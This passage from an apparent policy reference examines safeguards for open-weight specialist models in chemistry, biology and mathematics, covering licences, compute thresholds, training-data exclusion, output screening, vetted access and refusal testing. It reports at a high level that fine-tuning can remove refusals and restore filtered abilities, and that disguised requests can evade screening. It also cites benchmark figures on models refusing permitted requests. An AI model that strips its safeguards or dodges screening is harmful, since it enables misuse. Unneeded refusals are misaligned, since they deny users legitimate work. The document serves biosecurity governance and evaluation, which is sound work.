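Several models in this field use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which lists forbidden uses. But DeepSeek's own licence, which covers the DeepSeekMath weights, forbids military use and any use that breaks the law. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1 bans military uses and the development of illegal weapons, and also applies to specialist models built on Llama 3.1, such as OpenMath2-Llama.

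A developer can enforce such terms on its own website, where it can see requests and close accounts. In its terms for Gemma 2, Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely", but it has no way to switch off a copy on someone's home computer.

To enforce the licence on a downloaded model, the developer would have to learn of the misuse, identify the user and sue, possibly in another country. Misuse is hard to detect because the model sends no record of its use to anyone, and the user is hard to identify if they downloaded a renamed or compressed copy from a stranger. A user who got the weights from a third party may also never have agreed to the licence. The developer could rely on copyright instead, but it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, since a training program, not a person, sets their values.

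A licence also does little to deter someone who wants to poison people. Countries that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention must make it a crime to produce or use chemical weapons, and someone willing to risk a long prison sentence will not worry much about breach of contract.

Licence restrictions on how a model is used work better on people who have something to lose. A drug company's lawyers will read the terms before its chemists download a model, and a hosting website may remove a version that breaks those terms. These users are less likely to build a weapon, but a licence can still stop careless uses, such as offering a research model to the public as a source of medical advice.

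### Why a lower threshold would not be enough

Compute has advantages as a trigger for these laws. A developer can estimate it before training begins, a regulator can check it against hardware records, and a high threshold spares small laboratories the cost of compliance. It is also a reasonable guide to the ability of general models, which lead in most fields. If open specialist mathematics models add little dangerous ability, it does not matter much that these laws do not cover them.

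Relying on compute is harder to justify in chemistry. ether0's last main training stage used about one 2,500th of California's compute threshold, yet the model beat much larger ones at designing molecules. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) explains that compute is also an imprecise measure of ability, because model design and training methods can greatly change the number of operations. A developer with good data from one field may need very little compute.

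In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but set a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold would not have covered ether0, because its training data were mostly about small molecules.

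Lowering the general threshold would cover many harmless models along with the few that matter. A threshold of $10^{22}$ would cover DeepSeekMath, ether0 and many ordinary chatbots. It would probably still miss the drug-design program that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used to design poisons.

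## What tests and release conditions would fit narrow models

Few laws require the developer of a specialist model to test it for harmful uses, so most developers decide for themselves what to test and how to release the model. The table compares six choices. The comparison is this reference's own, but others proposed the safeguards.

| Choice | What it stops | Cost to legitimate users | After open release |
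|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Nothing | None | Nothing to remove |
| Refusal training | Casual requests for harmful help | Some needless refusals | Users can train it away |
| Leaving hazardous data out of training | Skills that depend on those data | Weaker help with defensive research | Users can add the data back |
| Screening outside the model | Requests and designs that look dangerous | Delays and wrongly blocked work | Users can leave it out, but suppliers can still check orders |
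| Vetted access | Most anonymous misuse | Paperwork, and exclusion of some genuine researchers | Does not survive |
| Withholding | All outside use of the model | Loss of the model | Does not survive |

Developers can combine these measures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, recommends several layers of protection because no single one is enough. (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) is about biological models, but the same reasoning applies to chemistry.)

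Developers who withhold a model can still release it later, but open release is permanent. Tse and colleagues therefore want open-weight developers to set more cautious triggers for testing before release. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes using the embargo period before release for such tests. Withholding a model for much longer achieves little if others publish something similar. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones.

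### Leaving hazardous data out

Biology offers the best evidence on data exclusion, because developers of open biological models have already tried it. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from more than 128,000 genomes, can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), from the nonprofit Arc Institute, explains that the institute's scientists excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. They then published the model's weights, code and training data.

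EvolutionaryScale took a similar approach with its protein model, ESM3. It offers the main model through a hosted service and publishes the weights of a smaller version, ESM3-open. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers as saying they removed sequences unique to viruses, and sequences from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins, from the open version's training data.

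In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins to measure the effect of excluding them. Larger models were better at predicting how mutations affect a protein. On viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones (95% interval 13% to 60%), compared with 99% as much on other proteins.

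Exclusion removed much of the targeted ability and left the rest almost intact. But researchers who design vaccines and antiviral drugs lose the same help that attackers do.

The protection does not last once people can change the weights. Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of the lost performance by fine-tuning on the missing proteins, at low cost. Black and colleagues recovered some of Evo 2's missing ability, though the model still performed worse than a purpose-built tool. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that filtering alone was not enough. These studies measured predictions about viruses, not whether anyone could use the models to cause harm.

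Leaving hazardous text out of a language model's training data seems to protect it for longer than adding safeguards later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to harmful fine-tuning as safeguards added after pretraining did.

Another option is to restrict access to training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes keeping a narrow set of hazardous data in secure computing environments, where vetted researchers could still train models on them. This would work best for new data, since nobody can withdraw sequences that are already public.

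Excluding hazardous training data would be harder for a model that designs molecules. A biologist can remove viruses from a dataset by name, but toxicity occurs throughout ordinary medicinal chemistry, and a model needs toxic examples to learn what drug designers should avoid. A Lean prover's training data contain little that would be worth removing.

### How few biological models have safeguards

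Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most of them from universities. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, and more than half of those were leading general language models. Among the other models, 1.4%, or about 17, had one. Only 2.3% of all the models came with a report of tests for dangerous abilities.

Epoch AI used a language model to extract this information from papers, then checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. The check would catch safeguards reported by mistake but not ones the language model missed. Some versions of ether0's paper, for example, leave out its safety stage. The true share may therefore be somewhat higher.

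Many of these models may be harmless, so a low share is not necessarily alarming. The low rate of testing is more worrying, because without tests it is hard to know which models are harmless. About a fifth of the models were fine-tuned versions of others, and 58 of them came from a single family, ESM-2. Testing a few popular starting models would therefore give many developers useful information about their own models.

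### Screening outside the model

A company that hosts a model can check each request and each design before returning an answer. ChemGuard-MS does this for chemistry. Shao and colleagues tested whether parts of the system, given only records from before certain drugs were controlled, would have flagged those drugs. Screening by structural similarity and physical properties missed compounds whose core structure was new to those records. A model that designs new molecules could produce many such compounds.

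*BioFirewall* (2026) describes similar software for biology. The software screens designs, attaches a signed record to each one, and monitors whole sessions for harmless-looking requests that add up to something dangerous. It also has access tiers, but a host would have to connect its own identity-checking service. New ways of disguising a request remain an unsolved problem.

Unlike this software, checks by suppliers still work after a model is openly released, because they apply no matter which model produced the design. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) called the screening of DNA orders "particularly promising", partly for this reason. Chemical suppliers and cloud laboratories can also check orders, though this causes some delays for legitimate customers.

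### Vetted access

The most detailed proposal for vetting users of biological models comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four risk levels, with stricter conditions for downloading a model than for using it through a hosted service.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
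|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

At the lowest level of checking, a developer might confirm a user's email address and institutional affiliation. Stricter checks could include a video call, evidence of scientific work and, for a specific project, grant documents. Access should require stricter checks if the model has abilities that someone could misuse, especially if it was also trained on new experimental data, produces novel designs or works across many organisms.

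Hosting can also widen access, because users do not need their own hardware or the skill to install the model. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, says it plans to use tiered access for its platform of data and biological AI tools.

Carter and Butchello include tools that design small molecules, so their framework applies to ether0. On this reference's reading, ether0 belongs at level 2 or higher because it designs new molecules and can change their toxicity. At level 2, anyone could use it through FutureHouse's website, but only identifiable users could download the weights. FutureHouse instead let everyone download them. Arc Institute also released Evo 2 to everyone, although it closely resembles the framework's example of a level 2 model. Leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training data may justify a lower level.

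### Five tests

The following plan is this reference's own synthesis. It starts with what a model can do, because a developer who publishes the weights cannot rely on the model to keep refusing harmful requests.

| Test | Lean-only prover | Molecule designer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain ability against the starting model | Standard theorem sets and a few software-security tasks | Each design task separately, with a current general model as a second comparison |
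| General refusal against the starting model | 100 harmful requests in English, also scored for usefulness | 500 harmful requests, scored the same way |
| Harmful requests paired with permitted ones | Usually unnecessary | The main test, with at least 300 of each |
| Validity of outputs | The main test, with strict proof checking and expert review of statements | Automatic checks, then laboratory work on harmless designs |
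| Retest after further fine-tuning | Only if the starting model is not public | After harmless training and after a supervised attempt to remove refusals |

The biology benchmark *BioTIER* is a good template for the paired test. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists write 398 requests that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer, many of them on subjects close to the dangerous ones. They ran every request ten times on each of 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the requests it should refuse but answered only 76.3% of those it should answer.

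The benchmark also distinguishes between 249 requests that a developer should not answer for ordinary users or most scientists and 149 that it might answer for vetted scientists.

Developers should test the specialist and its comparison models at about the same time. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A downloaded model doesn't change unless someone modifies it, so its results stay valid for longer.

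### How many requests are enough

Suppose that a model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{100}$. The highest rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

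The model could therefore still answer about 3% of such requests. When a test has no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of requests. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 requests without a failure. A single failure in 100 raises the upper limit from about 3% to 4.7%.

Asking the same question ten times doesn't count as ten independent requests, though it shows whether the model answers consistently. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. A model that refuses 300 questions about well-known poisons may still answer one about an unfamiliar poison.

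Comparing two models also takes a fairly large sample. If the starting model refuses 90% of requests and the specialist refuses 80%, testing each model on 100 requests gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points for the difference. The 10-point drop is only twice the standard error, so it is borderline evidence of a real difference. With 500 requests each, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and the same drop is clear evidence.

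### Why a prover and a molecule designer need different plans

If a university group trains a prover from a public base model and the prover writes only Lean, its answers to harmful English requests will probably be useless, and 100 requests are enough to check this. Retesting it after fine-tuning would add little, because anyone who wants a harmful chatbot can fine-tune the public base model directly.

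Paired requests make little sense for this prover either, because a theorem about a program looks the same whether a maintainer or an attacker submits it. The more likely harm is that someone trusts a proof that doesn't establish what they think it does, so the developer should spend most of its effort on strict checkers and on reading the theorem statements. A model like Leanstral, which also writes English and runs commands, also needs the broader tests.

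A dangerous request to a molecule-design model can look like ordinary chemistry, so in the paired test the developer should ask the same technical question about a known weapon and about a legitimate compound with a similar structure. The test should cover every kind of input the model accepts and include some unfamiliar compounds. The developer should report the results for each group separately.

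Testing whether a molecule-design model's outputs are valid eventually requires a laboratory. Kumar and colleagues distinguish between recovering known reactions from a benchmark and succeeding in a new experiment, which is stronger evidence. For example, the chemistry model Chemma helped chemists find suitable conditions for an unreported reaction within 15 experimental runs. Developers can run this kind of test using only harmless compounds.

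The retest measures how much of a model's refusal behavior survives harmless fine-tuning and deliberate attempts to remove it. Yet Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported deliberately fine-tuning it to be harmful as a test before release. Few small teams have the expertise to run such a test safely.

An easier substitute is to test the model before its safety training. FutureHouse already had a version of ether0 that had been trained in chemistry but not yet trained to refuse requests. Testing that version would have given a reasonable first estimate of the abilities a user could recover from the public model, although further fine-tuning could also add new ones.

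The form of release should depend on the test results. If the version without refusals adds little to what public tools can do, open release is reasonable, and refusal training is an inexpensive extra precaution. If it is much better than those tools at designing dangerous compounds, the developer should keep the weights private and offer a hosted version with screening and vetted users. Developers can openly release a prover that passes its validity tests, along with the checker and the test results.

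### The burden on small teams

Academic developers have good reasons to worry about such requirements. Small organizations told Carter and Butchello about cloud-computing bills and legal fees, and some university groups would struggle to keep checking users as staff leave. Many journals and funders also expect researchers to publish their data and tools. Vetting also favors established institutions and may deter scientists who fear that identifying themselves could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

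Matching the tests to the model avoids much of this burden. The prover's refusal test produces 200 answers, 100 from each model. At two minutes an answer, one person could score them in about seven hours. The molecule designer's two refusal tests produce 1,600 answers, which would take about 53 hours to score, and the retest would add more. That is substantial work for a small group, but modest compared with building the model.

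Rules can also apply only to some models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) recommended extra scrutiny for certain biological models, including those whose developers claim capabilities of concern. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap hosting for developers who manage access responsibly. Developers of lower-risk models can use Hugging Face's existing option to require registration before download.

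People disagree about whether such measures should be compulsory. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that voluntary commitments are not enough and calls for mandatory rules for advanced biological models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that in 2024 a US government agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor models and respond as they improve.

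Openness also helps safety research. Black et al. and Wei et al. could test Evo 2's safeguard because Arc Institute had published the model's weights. A vetting system could have given them the same access, but probably more slowly.

### Whether removable safeguards only reassure

Some critics think safeguards on open models mainly make developers feel better. Anyone determined to misuse a model can remove them, and a reported refusal rate may give the public false confidence. For example, Arc Institute announced that its scientists had ensured Evo 2 "would not return productive answers" about the excluded pathogens, but it could safely promise this only for the model as released, not for copies that others had fine-tuned.

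The criticism is right about determined attackers, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises another objection to restricting open weights. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models, and researchers have used these services to weaken refusals too, which restricting downloads does not prevent. But a company can inspect the training data, monitor the resulting model and shut it down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public.

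A developer can avoid false reassurance by not counting safeguards that users can remove as a reason for open release, and by describing the limits of those safeguards in the model card. For ether0, the model card would report the 80% refusal rate, the number and type of questions used to measure it, the results for the version without safety training, and a warning that users can remove the refusals.
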